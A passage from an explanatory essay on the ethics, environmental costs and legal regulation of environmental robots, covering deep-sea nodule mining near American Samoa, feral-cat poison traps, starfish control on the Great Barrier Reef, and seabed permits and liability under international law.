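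Local and Indigenous communities may object to the project itself, whatever the robot does. In November 2026, the United States auctioned two 20-year seabed mining leases near American Samoa despite "passionate opposition" from residents and three lawsuits (Wieffering, 2026, *Trump administration auctions deep-sea mining leases near American Samoa*). Activists from across the Pacific protested outside the auction (Tomassoni, 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*). Using a gentler collecting robot would not address the objection of people who say they should have had a part in the decision. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which is not a binding treaty, calls on states to seek free and informed consent before approving projects that affect Indigenous lands or resources.

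Communities may also know of hazards that a deployer has missed. Some Aboriginal people in Australia's deserts hunt feral cats for food. Poisoned cats may travel up to about 1.3 kilometres before they die. Pedler and colleagues call for tests of how much poison remains in the carcasses. Anyone installing the device should first ask who hunts nearby.

The robot itself uses energy and becomes waste. Robohub's *Reimagining robotics for sustainability* (2026) reports the roboticist Aude Billard's point that a robot that installs solar panels may not be sustainable if building and running it costs more than the clean energy is worth. Suppose making a marine robot emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, and each working day saves 10 kilograms by replacing a boat trip. The robot needs 200 working days to offset those emissions. If it sinks on day 50, it has increased emissions overall and left a battery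 on the seabed. Researchers in Switzerland have made a small monitoring robot out of fish food, which avoids the waste but suits light sensors better than heavy tools.

Doing nothing also causes harm, and the amount differs greatly between these projects. Waiting for a perfect robot to control crown-of-thorns starfish would mean losing coral. An adult starfish can eat up to 10 square metres of coral a year, so 200 correct injections could spare up to 2,000 square metres annually. A fifth outbreak is now emerging on the Great Barrier Reef, although the government already spends about 20 million Australian dollars a year on control (Xinhua's *Starfish, urchins devastate Australia's reefs, scientists warn* (2026)).

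Seabed nodules will still be there in 20 years, so society can reverse a decision to wait, but it cannot put the nodules back after mining them. Supporters of mining make a serious point when they argue that delay means more mines on land, which also do damage. Still, reversibility is part of what makes a risk acceptable, so the case for an early start is much weaker for seabed mining than for starfish control.

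### Permits, treaties and the open sea

An ecobot may need several permits within one country. Pedler and colleagues worked under a permit from Australia's pesticide regulator, an animal ethics approval, a state scientific licence and a risk assessment by the parks service. The parks service allowed only the strict setting for the first 24 months. Other regulators could copy this restriction, because it lets a public body rather than the manufacturer decide how to weigh missed cats against sprayed kangaroos.

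Wildlife law can also stop a project that has other approvals. Three days before the American Samoa auction, a court ordered the US fisheries service to assess the effects on endangered species more thoroughly. At sea, the international collision rules of 1972 require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing", and it is unsettled whether a robot boat's cameras and microphones are enough.

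Beyond national waters, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea puts seabed minerals under the International Seabed Authority. Companies and agencies need a sponsoring state and a contract with the Authority. They must also submit an environmental impact statement at least a year before a test like Eureka III's. Germany's geological agency, BGR, holds the contract for that test site and will do the monitoring, while Impossible Metals builds and tests the robot. In June 2026, the Authority's staff asked BGR for missing details, including those on the sensors, the sediment clouds and "overall system control". The staff should insist on the details about control, because they determine who can stop the robot and how.

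The High Seas Treaty, in force since January 2026, requires its members to assess activities that could harm the open ocean. This requirement would be relevant to a fleet of robots that caught marine life while clearing plastic.

If Eureka III damaged the seabed outside its test area, BGR would have to answer to the Authority first. In 2011, judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a contractor is liable for damage caused by its wrongful acts. A sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. The judges recognized that some damage might go uncompensated and suggested a trust fund. This risk is smaller with BGR because it is a German federal agency, whereas a small private company could go bankrupt.

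The United States has not joined the Convention and issues its own licences under a 1980 law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, expects a decision by mid-December 2026 on its application to explore and mine in international waters (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). Conservation groups sued in September, alleging that the responsible agency had published none of the relevant documents, including studies of the likely effects (the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)). A company with such a permit would answer to American regulators and courts for its work on a seabed that, under the Convention, belongs to humanity as a whole. If its robot left the permitted area, an outsider who wanted to know why might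 depend on the US government alone to obtain the log.
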